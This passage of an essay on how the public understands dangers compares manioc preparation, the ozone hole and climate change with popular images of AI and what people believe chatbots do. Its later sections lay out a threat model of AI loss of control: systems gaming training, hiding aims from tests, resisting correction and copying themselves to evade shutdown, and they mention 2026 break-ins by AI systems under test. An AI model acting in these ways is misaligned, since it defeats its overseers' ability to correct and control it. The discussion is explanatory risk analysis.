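The result has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) reported three replications with preregistered analyses and about a thousand participants in total. As in the original study, trying to explain a policy made people less confident that they understood it, but their positions did not become more moderate. Steven Sloman, one of the original researchers, and Marc-Lluís Vives have since argued for a narrower claim, which may be right, that the method works for policies people judge by their consequences but not for those that touch on values they hold sacred.

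The finding that survived is more useful here. People can discover that they don't understand a policy without changing their opinion of it, so that opinion can't have depended much on the feeling of understanding. Among Ranney and Clark's Berkeley students, the explanation instead raised ratings of their own knowledge from 4.5 to 5.6 on a nine-point scale, but their acceptance of global warming rose by only a third of a point.

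### Practices that nobody needs to understand

Bitter manioc, or cassava, is a staple root crop that releases cyanide when people crush or digest it. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid, but leave the solids to stand for a couple of days before baking them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), doubts that any individual could have worked this out. Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but the remaining cyanide causes harm over years. A cook who reasoned from what she could see, instead of doing what her mother did, might well drop the later steps, save hours of work, and slowly poison her family.

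In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) reproduced something like this in a laboratory. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track faster by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five people, with five attempts each, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 such chains, the wheels became clearly faster from the first person to the last.

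Participants also saw pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass lies at the start. The last people in the chains predicted no better than the first, even though their wheels were much faster. In a second set of chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels any faster. The theories tended to cover only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory concentrated on that factor and neglected the other. So an incomplete explanation can narrow what people try, and Au's method would carry the same risk if the biology left out something important.

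But the wheel gave an exact speed after every attempt, and a bad arrangement did no harm. The results of preparing manioc are slower to appear and less clear, and cooks presumably took many generations to arrive at a safe method. In both cases the task stayed the same, so what had worked before would work again.

Manioc also illustrates how easily people can cut a safety rule short when following it becomes expensive and nobody can explain what it is for. Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and some communities there still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning. People in the Bandundu region of what was then Zaire did have a safe method, which included soaking the roots for several days. When a new road made it profitable to sell more manioc in Kinshasa, many families shortened the soaking. Researchers linked this to outbreaks of konzo,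 a disease that permanently paralyses the legs.

The Hong Kong pupils were in a similar position. Their rule about masks was sound, but it didn't cover lessons where they couldn't wear one. In March 2020 there was hardly any rule to follow, and people who relied on their intuitions about growth were badly wrong. Understanding seems to matter most when a danger is new, or when an old one takes a form that the existing rule wasn't made for. It matters much less when people already have a safe practice, developed through long trial and error, and only have to keep following it.

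Loss of control of AI is a danger of the new sort. No practice for preventing it has survived generations of testing, and a single failure could do too much harm for us to learn from it. The engineers who design the safeguards and the officials who write the rules have to improvise, so they need to reason about how loss of control could happen. Not everyone has to do this, but the public needs to understand enough to tell whether the rules still fit when the technology changes, or when a company says it can no longer afford to follow them.

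## Simple images in place of mechanisms: the ozone hole and climate change

Few people will study an explanation of a new danger, even one as short as Ranney and Clark's 400 words on the greenhouse effect, but many will pick up an image of it. In the late 1980s people learned to picture the loss of ozone high above the Earth as a hole in a shield, and far more people knew this image than knew the chemistry. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), an article that doubted the danger, cites a poll in which 94% of Americans had heard about the thinning ozone layer.

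A *bridging metaphor* is a familiar image that lets people grasp a technical danger without knowing the science behind it. If a good metaphor is enough to make people concerned, they may not need to know how the danger works.

### What the hole had and the greenhouse lacked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam packaging. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which normally blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. People soon called this seasonal thinning a hole, although it is not an actual hole (*Ozone Hole*, 2019).

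In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) asked why ozone loss attracted public concern and even some public understanding when climate change, in his view, attracted neither. He assumed that most people know little science. As specialists learn more, everyone else knows a smaller share of what specialists know, and modern societies give people little reason to catch up, so a technical danger has to reach them through things they already know.

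Ungar's first condition for this is a bridging metaphor drawn from popular culture. The New American's *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism*, an article hostile to climate campaigners, quotes him at greater length on how the ozone metaphor works. A damaged shield lets lethal rays through, and anyone who had watched *Star Trek* or *Star Wars* knew this was bad. A hole in a shield is also plainly a fault. The greenhouse effect sounds natural and harmless by comparison, and without it the Earth would be frozen. People who hear the phrase still have to learn that there can be too much of the effect.

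His second condition is a *hot crisis*, in which a danger feels immediate, concrete and part of everyday life. Ozone loss threatened people with skin cancer, and they could take precautions before going to the beach. *Wolf!*, an editorial by Brooks for oceanographers, describes the hole as a popular topic in aeroplanes and back yards. Brooks also thought the public discounted it. Some people had read that the extra ultraviolet light would only bring northern countries up to the levels already normal at the equator, and wondered what the fuss was about.

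News coverage does not seem to explain why ozone did better. According to Pongiglione (2012), in *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue*, Ungar found that climate change had twice as many stories as ozone on the evening news of the three main American networks, and about as much space as ozone in the *New York Times*. Climate change also had a brief hot crisis. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found that scientists' warnings drew little attention until the drought of summer 1988 frightened people, and that people became less receptive as the drought receded.

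Part of Ungar's comparison is out of date. In a 2009 European survey that Pongiglione cites, only 10% said climate change was not a serious problem, so people evidently came to worry about it widely without a better metaphor. But just 5% thought of the environment as a problem in their own lives. This fits Ungar's second condition quite well, since people thought the danger was serious but did not feel it was close to them.

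### Sprays, substitutes and the treaty

Americans began turning away from aerosol sprays about ten years before anyone had heard of the ozone hole. The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that fluorocarbons released from aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Later histories give a larger drop in demand for sprays, between a half and two-thirds.

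Most of this happened before the federal government acted. Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays in June 1975, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy. The National Academy of Sciences backed Molina and Rowland's hypothesis only in September 1976, and it still advised the government to postpone regulation. The national phase-out began in October 1978.

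The image of a hole therefore cannot have caused the best-known change in consumer behaviour. Shoppers in 1975 had already heard the other parts of Ungar's metaphor, that their hair spray might damage a protective layer and give people skin cancer. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, thinks the spray can mattered because it connected a global threat with an everyday object that people could give up without changing how they lived. Manufacturers also deserve some of the credit. According to the EPA release, many had already switched to other propellants or to pumps, so customers could keep buying the same brand.

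The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted CFCs worldwide, came much later, on 16 September 1987. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* records that the United States and 22 other countries signed it and promised to halve certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* sets out the conventional account, in which scientists became certain, the public heard about it and demanded action, governments responded, and companies then invented substitutes.

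This account only roughly fits the United States in the 1970s, since shoppers acted before scientists were certain and other propellants were on sale before the ban. It fits Europe less well, because European governments also signed the treaty even though their consumers had hardly reacted to the first warnings. Maxwell (1997) gives a large role to DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer, which pursued its own economic interests under the threat of regulation at home. He also includes the political effect of the ozone hole among the causes, so the image may have mattered more to the treaty than to the shoppers. According to Meira Cartea, only a few industries made CFCs, and the same companies could profit from the replacements. Countries made large cuts with limited economic disruption, according to Resources' *The successful international response to stratospheric ozone depletion*. Falkner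 (2005) regards the 1987 agreement as only a partial solution, which later developments transformed.

Public concern probably explains most of the early fall in American spray use, because hardly any law yet required it. It may also have made the threat of regulation more credible to DuPont. It explains less of the treaty, which would have been much harder to agree if the alternatives had been expensive. Oil companies had no cheap replacement for petrol to sell in 1987, and motorists could not give up their cars as easily as they could change deodorants.

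Ungar set out to explain concern rather than treaties, but the cheap substitutes for CFCs are a problem for his argument too, because people may be readier to worry about a danger when the remedy costs them little. Ozone loss had a better metaphor, a more personal threat and a cheaper remedy than climate change, so comparing the two can't show how much the metaphor contributed.

### Whether people understood the cause

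The philosopher Pongiglione thinks the ozone case shows the importance of understanding. People can act against a danger, she argues, only if they know which of their own actions contribute to it. Those who knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer could boycott products that contained them, and those who knew that a thinner layer let through stronger rays could buy sunscreen. Climate change requires a longer chain of reasoning, from eating meat or imported fruit to greenhouse gases to temperature, and few people can follow it. In a 2008 European survey, 34% of those who had done nothing about climate change said they would like to act but did not know what to do. She accepts that knowing the cause is not enough to make people act, but thinks it is necessary.

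Her best evidence that people understood ozone loss comes from studies of schoolchildren. In a survey of 1,701 British pupils aged 11 to 16, 80% knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. About 70% of the youngest and 90% of the oldest knew that a thinner layer would let in more ultraviolet light and so make skin cancer more likely. Swedish pupils also understood that a barrier was getting thinner, though they were confused about what ozone was.

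These surveys appeared in 1994 and later, after years of news coverage, so they can't show what shoppers understood in 1975. Her evidence about behaviour has similar problems. She cites the sharp fall in CFC consumption between 1986 and 1991, but by then governments were forcing producers to cut. She also cites the Australians who took to sunscreen, but Australia's "Slip! Slop! Slap!" campaign began in 1980, five years before the discovery of the hole, and Australians had plenty of reason to fear the sun even with an intact ozone layer.

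Pongiglione disagrees with Ungar less than she seems to. She agrees that the picture of a damaged screen made the problem easier to grasp, and she doesn't think people had to understand the chemistry. By causal understanding she means knowing that sprays release a gas, the gas damages a layer, the damaged layer lets in rays, and the rays cause cancer. This is more than hazard knowledge because it includes the steps that lead to the harm, but a chemist would call it a very thin account of the mechanism. Ungar's metaphor conveys the later steps, and the warnings about spray cans supplied the first. From these few, roughly correct steps, people could learn both what to stop doing and what to protect.

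An image can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In June 2023, researchers gave 510 British adults a short text on the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints or greenwashing (misleading claims that a product is good for the environment). Some texts used only the image in the term itself, such as a garden greenhouse, while others mixed several images or used none. Readers given the single image rated their comprehension at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.02 for those given plain language. On a five-question fill-in-the-blank test, they scored 3.08, compared with 3.30 for the plain version, a difference that could be due to chance. The image improved only readers' own ratings of their understanding, though filling in blanks is a shallow test and most of these readers already knew a fair amount about the environment.

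Some comparisons do help. In an Australian study, people who read a comparison between carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and water in a bathtub were better at judging how far emissions would have to fall, although most still got the exact figure wrong. A bath keeps filling as long as water runs in faster than it drains, even if someone has turned the tap down a little. The comparison works because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere in the same way, and people need to understand this to judge how far emissions must fall.

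### When people reuse the image

Climate change became a prominent public issue after ozone loss, and many people understood it through the image they already had of the ozone hole. Psychologists discovered this using the *mental models method*. Researchers first work with experts to draw a diagram of a danger's causes and effects and the points where somebody could intervene. They then interview lay people, beginning with open questions that don't hint at the answers. They compare each statement with the diagram and record what people leave out, add and get wrong. Finally, they give a questionnaire to a larger group to estimate how common the main beliefs are.

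Ann Bostrom, Daniel Read and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied the method to climate change in two 1994 papers. Their interviewees mostly thought global warming was bad and likely. They also confused it with ozone loss, blamed it on spray cans and pollution in general, and expected more skin cancer. When asked about remedies, they tended to propose general pollution control and seldom mentioned carbon dioxide or energy use.

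Travis Reynolds and colleagues (2010) gave the 1992 questionnaire to a similar group of well-educated people. By 2009 respondents rarely volunteered ozone loss as a cause, and many more named energy use. But many still didn't realise that the warming comes mainly from carbon dioxide, or that most of the added carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas.

The confusion has also lasted elsewhere. In surveys reported by Meira Cartea, the share of Spaniards who thought it completely or probably true that climate change is a consequence of the ozone hole rose from 59% in 2000 to 71.1% in 2013. His article opens with a somewhat higher figure, claiming that eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change. Even the survey figures may overstate how many people had this idea in mind, because agreeing with a ready-made statement is easier than thinking of it.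 *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong*, by Fleming, Hayes and colleagues, reports interviews with 77 people in the United States in the winter of 2016–17. Nearly a third brought up ozone depletion. Some thought it caused climate change and others thought it was an effect.

Meira Cartea suggests that people save effort by building their idea of a new problem out of parts of an old one. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by slowing the escape of heat, which has nothing to do with the ozone hole. But a hole that lets in more sunlight seems like a good reason for the planet to get hotter, and one of Fleming and colleagues' interviewees, a 27-year-old man, explained global warming this way.

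The mistake contains some truth, since CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Hakai Magazine reports research attributing 30% of the warming between 1955 and 2005 to ozone-depleting substances, a much larger contribution than Meira Cartea allows. Getting rid of CFCs therefore helped the climate by keeping those gases out of the atmosphere, not by closing the ozone hole.

People with the wrong picture can easily choose the wrong remedy. Fleming and colleagues surveyed two samples of Americans, of 1,013 and 1,820 people. On average, respondents leaned towards saying that spray cans were a major cause of global warming, although the United States had banned CFCs from most of them nearly forty years earlier. Giving up hair spray would do almost nothing for the climate. Many Spaniards regard cancer as the main health threat from climate change, but someone who responds by using sunscreen is still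 unprotected from heatwaves. Earlier research reviewed by Fleming and colleagues found that people who blame air pollution favour controls on it, but such controls can remove soot from a power station's smoke without removing the carbon dioxide.

But people who made these errors tended to be more concerned. In the larger survey, people were about 4% more likely to be concerned for each step their answer on the ozone hole moved from "false", the right answer, toward "true". Those who blamed ozone loss, pollution and toxic waste were also more likely to support cuts in carbon emissions, an effective remedy. This held after the researchers allowed for politics and other knowledge about the climate. People who blamed natural variation in the climate were less concerned and less likely to support the cuts.

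The survey can't show whether the mistaken image makes people worry or whether people who worry about the environment blame everything that harms it. Either way, people with the mistaken image still supported the right policy when a researcher presented it, but they did less well when they had to think of a remedy themselves.

### The images people use for AI

AI has no single image comparable to the damaged shield of the ozone layer, and people borrow several. For *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) spent a year asking a nationally representative sample of Americans for metaphors for AI, and sorted more than 12,000 answers into 20 main types. Four familiar images show how much the choice matters, because each makes a different danger easy to see.

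Film robots make it easy to imagine machines that turn on people and can't be stopped, so they seem a good image for loss of control. But they also suggest a metal body and a hatred of humans, and an AI system needs neither to do harm. It could be a program on a rented server pursuing a badly chosen goal. Someone watching for an armed robot may see nothing to fear in a program that manages a company's accounts.

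Films may also have helped the ozone warning more than they help warnings about AI. *Star Wars* gave people the images of a shield and rays, but they had not seen a film in which hair spray destroyed the ozone layer. Films about AI depict the danger itself, so it is easy to dismiss a serious warning as the plot of *The Terminator*.

The image of a tool suggests that harm comes from bad users or faulty products. It leads to remedies that societies already have, such as safety standards and penalties for misuse, which are sensible against fraud or a dangerous medical device. Loss of control is hard to see in this picture because it leaves out that an AI system, unlike a hammer, chooses steps as it carries out a long task on a computer, including some that its user never thought of.

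People who picture AI as a mind can easily see how it might plan or deceive. They may also expect it to have human feelings, and trust a polite system because a person who talked like that would probably mean well. So this image could lower concern as easily as raise it. Over the year in which Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI, the metaphors became more human and markedly warmer. They also helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. These findings don't show how closely the metaphors match what people believe a chatbot actually does.

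Some people who build AI or warn about it say that developers *grow* these systems rather than build them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the comparison in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI would kill everyone, use it as a chapter title in a book from the same year. Developers choose the data and the training without deciding what each of the billions of numbers inside the system will do, much as a gardener can choose the seed and the soil without knowing how a plant's cells work. The comparison helps explain why developers can't simply find a faulty part and replace it.

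Of the four images, this one is closest to how developers make the systems, but it gives people little reason to worry because most things that people grow are harmless. Ungar saw the same weakness in the greenhouse image. The image of growing can also hide how much developers decide, including when to stop training and whether to release the result.

None of these images gives people an equivalent of the spray can, an everyday object that plainly contributes to the danger and that they can give up. Ungar's second condition is also largely unmet. The 2026 break-ins by AI systems under test were concrete enough, but most people had no contact with them, whereas ozone loss could harm anyone's skin.

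Researchers could test which of the four images serves the public best by assigning people to read about loss of control through one of them, or in plain language, and then measuring their concern. They should also ask people to suggest remedies before showing them a list. Someone who read about robots might propose banning armed machines, and someone who read about tools might propose training users. Either could become more worried and still overlook the people who decide how to train an AI system and when to release it.

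## What the public knows about how AI works

Describing AI systems as grown is most useful to people who would otherwise assume that programmers decide a chatbot's answers in advance. Surveys can show how many people assume this, but we need a correct account of how a chatbot works before we can judge the survey responses.

### How developers make a language model

Every chatbot is built on a language model. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "Put the kettle", a model might give "on" a probability of 90% and "Tuesday" almost none. A program usually picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that this repeats until the model predicts that the answer should stop.

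The calculation depends on a set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a computer takes passages from an enormous collection of text and compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its error is −log p. A probability of 100% gives an error of zero, 50% gives about 0.7, and 1% gives about 4.6. The computer works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this process across the whole collection.

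To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, many facts and some patterns of reasoning. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training text, which preserves its patterns but loses much of the detail. The model can still reproduce some famous passages word for word.

At this stage the model only continues text. It may respond to a question with three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions followed by good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lin points out that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so no one can remove the training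 like a filter to reveal a neutral machine.

Companies do write the training program and guidelines for how the model should behave, and they often add standing instructions to each conversation and separate filters that block some questions and answers. But nobody chooses the model's weights by hand. The weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do or what, if anything, it aims at. Researchers have linked some patterns in these numbers to particular ideas, but they can't yet interpret a whole model this way.

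Many AI products now do more than chat. A company can connect a language model to a web browser or a database and treat some of the model's output as commands. The results are added to the text, and the model predicts what comes next. The model is still predicting the next token at each step, but repeating this process lets the system carry out long tasks. In a genetics test that Lin cites, a model connected to online databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

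### How this could lead to loss of control

How a language model works is a separate question from how it could cause grave harm. The usual account of how humans could lose control of AI has five steps, and researchers dispute some of them much more than others.

1. Companies build systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and in time these systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers agree that the systems are improving but not on how far present methods can take them.
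2. Training favours whatever scores well, which isn't always what the developers want, so a system can end up pursuing something else. Researchers have often seen training reward the wrong thing, such as computer code that passes its tests without doing its job. They disagree about whether this gives a system lasting aims that it would pursue in new situations.
3. The developers don't notice, because they can't read the aims in the weights and the system behaves well when they test it. Hardly anyone claims that present methods of inspection are complete, but some researchers expect them to improve in time.
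4. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources and avoids correction, so the system acts to secure these things. Sceptics such as LeCun reply that people seek power because of how they evolved, and that machines need not be like them.
5. People try to stop the system and fail, with catastrophic results. This is probably the most disputed step. Sceptics expect people to spot trouble early and switch the system off, while those who warn of the danger think it could by then have copied itself elsewhere.

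The 2026 break-ins by AI systems during testing support the idea that such systems can go beyond what their developers intended. The break-ins don't show whether people would fail to stop a more capable system.

Moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the outcome. The chance of catastrophe by this route is the product of five probabilities, each being the chance that a step happens if the earlier ones have. Someone who gives every step 80% gets a 33% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives every step 50% gets 3%.

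For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing about AI most worried them. Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk and 4% named keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, while 11% named malicious use and 10% named misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers regard AI as a normal technology.

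But someone who thinks catastrophe fairly likely, and fraud certain, might well name fraud. Loss of control was not the leading worry among the roughly 3,700 researchers who answered this question, but their answers don't show how many of them reject the account. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of an AI society in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work). That is more direct evidence of doubt about the first step. Both surveys took place before the large advances of 2025 and 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

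People can follow the five steps without having heard of tokens or logarithms, but they do need to know that nobody wrote the system's behaviour line by line and that nobody can check its aims by reading it. Anyone who is wrong about these facts will struggle to see how a system could acquire an aim that nobody gave it, or how its developers could fail to notice.

### What Americans think a chatbot does

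In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. They published the full data, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the answers to four questions that tested knowledge.

Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But only 28% knew that a chatbot answers a question by guessing the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

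The 28% who answered correctly were barely more than the 25% expected if people had chosen among the four answers at random. Random answers would have spread evenly over the four options, but nearly half of respondents chose the database and hardly any chose the human writer, so they were not simply guessing. Many Americans seem to have a definite but mistaken idea of how a chatbot works.

Using chatbots did not help. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer and 44% chose the database. This fits Zemla and Corral's distinction between using a device and knowing how it works.

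People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. Some 39% correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for how to write and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users were more likely than others to be right. Older people tended to choose the rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly. So the public is divided about whether anyone wrote the system's behaviour by hand, and the account of loss of control depends on two facts, one of which is that nobody did.

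The database answer is an understandable mistake. Many chatbots can now search the web and add what they find to the text they are working from, so a person who has watched one do this has some reason to think it looks things up. But the chatbot doesn't find an exact answer and pass it on, and it can sound just as confident when it has found nothing relevant. Only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI system making things up.

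People's ratings of their own knowledge suggest a better-informed public. In a Quinnipiac University (2025) poll that April, 12% of Americans felt they knew a great deal about AI and 35% a good amount. Even if everyone who could give the right answer about chatbots was among that 47%, about 19% of Americans would have claimed good knowledge of AI and still got the question wrong. This is only a rough comparison, because the two polls asked different people. Someone can also know a good deal about what AI is doing to schools or jobs without knowing how it produces a sentence.

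The question also tests only one fact and lets people choose from supplied answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) used a similar question to check whether people had understood its explanation of how language models work. The wrong options were that the models copy text, use search engines or follow strict rules. Both research teams evidently expected people to think that a chatbot retrieves answers or follows fixed instructions.

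*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another question from Pew's February 2026 survey, which asked what technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Only 3% named search engines, so people who think a chatbot works like a search engine don't necessarily think of them as the same product. But the question was about technology in general, and someone who thinks first of ChatGPT might still imagine a robot when a pollster asks about danger.

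None of the Searchlight questions analysed there is about how AI could cause grave harm. Open-ended questions come closer. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that when Americans who call AI unsafe explain why in their own words, they mainly say that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it lacks sufficient control and regulation. Someone who complains of too little control could be worried about losing control of AI, but someone who mentions control alongside regulation more likely wants the government to do more.

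### What a wrong picture would lead people to expect

The knowledge questions don't show what people expect to go wrong, so what each picture implies about danger is a matter of inference.

If a chatbot looked up answers in a database, the worst it could do would be to return a false record or reveal a private one, and someone could then correct or delete that record. A database has no aims and takes no action, so people who think chatbots work this way have no reason to expect one to deceive anybody. A warning about loss of control would make little sense to them. *How do people think AI works?* suggests that they may also trust a chatbot's answers too much, because they mistake invented sentences for verified facts.

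People who believe that a chatbot follows a script would assume that someone wrote any harmful response and could delete it. They could still be very worried about AI, but they would worry about the writers' politics, greed or carelessness. They might reasonably want an inspector to read every script before a company released it. A language model contains no such script, so inspection would protect people only from harm caused by the parts that companies do write by hand. The small group who believe that a human types each answer would presumably look for a dishonest employee.

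The script picture is partly right about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refuses to discuss some subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests. According to Lin, some of these refusals come from separate filters in the company's app, which the company can switch off. The rest come from the weights, as a result of training, so outsiders could not delete them like a line of text. Outsiders did greatly reduce these refusals by training the model on uncensored answers, or by finding and removing the weights most associated with censorship. The model kept most of its other abilities.

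So developers can remove some unwanted behaviour even if they didn't write it. But the outsiders knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to remove, and could check their work by asking the model about Tiananmen. In the account of loss of control, developers haven't noticed the unwanted behaviour, and it doesn't appear in tests.

The correct answer, that a chatbot predicts the next word, can also mislead people. They may decide that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", the phone feature that finishes their sentences, and so cannot be dangerous. Lin lists this as one of six misconceptions because it treats the way developers first train a model as a limit on what the finished product can do. A system that predicts a command, receives the result and predicts another can book a flight or break into a computer. Someone in the 28% could therefore be just as unprepared for a warning about loss of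 control as someone who imagines a database.

To test these inferences, researchers could find out how each person pictures AI working, then describe a system that has started misleading its operators and ask what the engineers should do about it. People who picture a script should be more likely than others to propose finding and deleting the bad instruction. If all the groups gave similar answers, the pictures would matter less than the inferences suggest. That is possible, since many people may never use their idea of how a chatbot works when they think about its dangers. Most of the people Ranney and Clark questioned in San Diego accepted global warming without knowing its mechanism. Similarly, someone who pictures a chatbot as a database could fear a robot uprising because of a film.

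### Why the explanation does not reach people

*What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center. Most of them visited at least one page that mentioned AI, but visits to pages that dealt with it in depth were relatively rare. About six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary. Many people may first meet AI in search results, which could explain why they think it looks things up, but nobody has shown that the belief comes from there.

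Critics often blame journalists for describing AI as if it were a person. Lin cites research showing that computer scientists increasingly use such language in their papers and that news reports amplify it. News coverage also emphasized danger more after the release of ChatGPT. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the human-like wording matters. They edited explanatory articles on language models and on recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products, into two versions each. One version called recommendation systems "smart engines", for example, and the other "complex sets of algorithms". Each American participant read one version of an article on one topic and answered questions about AI before and after.

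The wording made almost no difference to how people's opinions changed, even though a single reading session can change opinions. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe and came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. For safety testing, the results were about 37 times as likely if opinions had really changed as if they had not. It was unclear if the warnings affected views on whether humans could lose control of AI.

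Rewriting news stories in more mechanical language therefore seems unlikely to change much by itself, at least straight away. But Hou and colleagues measured opinions, and a reader could keep the same opinion of AI while getting a false idea of how it works. Their study also doesn't rule out a gradual effect from reading such language for years.

Some misunderstanding clearly comes from technical terms that borrow everyday words. In the Searchlight survey, 21% took "hallucination" to mean that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Companies add to the confusion by giving product features names such as "memory". Lin explains that ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, the company has usually stored notes elsewhere and added them to the text the model receives.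 A user who doesn't know this may think that the model learns from every conversation, or that nobody is keeping a record. Terms such as "guardrail" and "safety filter" also suggest a barrier around the model, but it refuses dangerous requests largely because of training that changed its weights and could have other effects.

Professional bodies can also explain AI incorrectly. Lin examined the rules that several academic publishers and psychology associations give their authors. One set warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is sensible, but Lin thinks it encourages readers to see the models as only generating text and to forget that a product may check its answers against other sources. The rules contain little about how further training changes a model, the part of the mechanism that matters most for loss of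 control.

Experts also disagree about what a good explanation would be. Among the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 5% named the public's poor understanding of AI as their greatest worry. One complained that people fail to see that current AI is not intelligent but "a fancy description of various statistical methods", though Lin calls a similar view a misconception. Another wanted people to know roughly how AI works, as they should with a washing machine or a car. That may be a lower standard than the researcher intended, since Rozenblit and Keil's work on zips and can openers suggests that people understand everyday devices less well than they think.

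Part of the mechanism is also hard to explain because nobody fully knows it. Engineers can say exactly how a computer adjusts the weights, but not why a particular set of weights produces a particular answer. One of the articles that Hou and colleagues used also states that "nobody fully understands" how large language models work. This is one of the two facts on which the account of loss of control depends, because developers who could read a model's aims could also correct them. A writer with little space might still leave it out because it sounds like a gap in the explanation.

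People who use AI a lot learn mainly about the faults they can see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short stories about a fictional chatbot. In one, someone asks it for nut-free recipes because a dinner guest has an allergy. About half of the participants read only the start of a story and imagined what could go wrong. They most often thought of poor answers (28% of responses) and made-up ones (27%). They rarely thought of malicious use, or of how companies collect data or fail to disclose what their systems can't do.

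The stories partly explain this, because in most of them participants had to imagine themselves using Waso, which does not naturally make people think of criminals. Participants seldom thought of misuse themselves, but when they read a complete story in which someone misused the chatbot, they tended to think it likely to happen in real life. The sample was also far from typical, since 93% already used AI tools that generate text or images. Li and colleagues suggest that users notice the failures they experience directly and miss those that begin with decisions made during design and release.

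This would explain why regular users did no better than other people on the Searchlight question, and it is a particular problem for loss of control. A user can catch a chatbot inventing a court case, and may then check its answers more carefully. But a system would acquire the wrong aims during training, inside a company's data centre, months before most people could use it. If it then behaved well in tests, the finished product could give polite and accurate answers every day without giving users any hint that something was wrong.

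## Whether people who know more about AI worry more

Someone may know about AI from using a chatbot every day, from studying how engineers train one, or from reading the argument that future systems could escape control. Daily users mostly get polite, useful answers, which might reassure them. An engineer sees how often current systems fail and may find it hard to imagine one that nobody can stop. The argument about loss of control is meant to worry people. If some kinds of knowledge raise worry and others lower it, answers to a question as broad as "How much do you know about AI?" could show no relationship with worry.

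### Self-ratings, tests and everyday use

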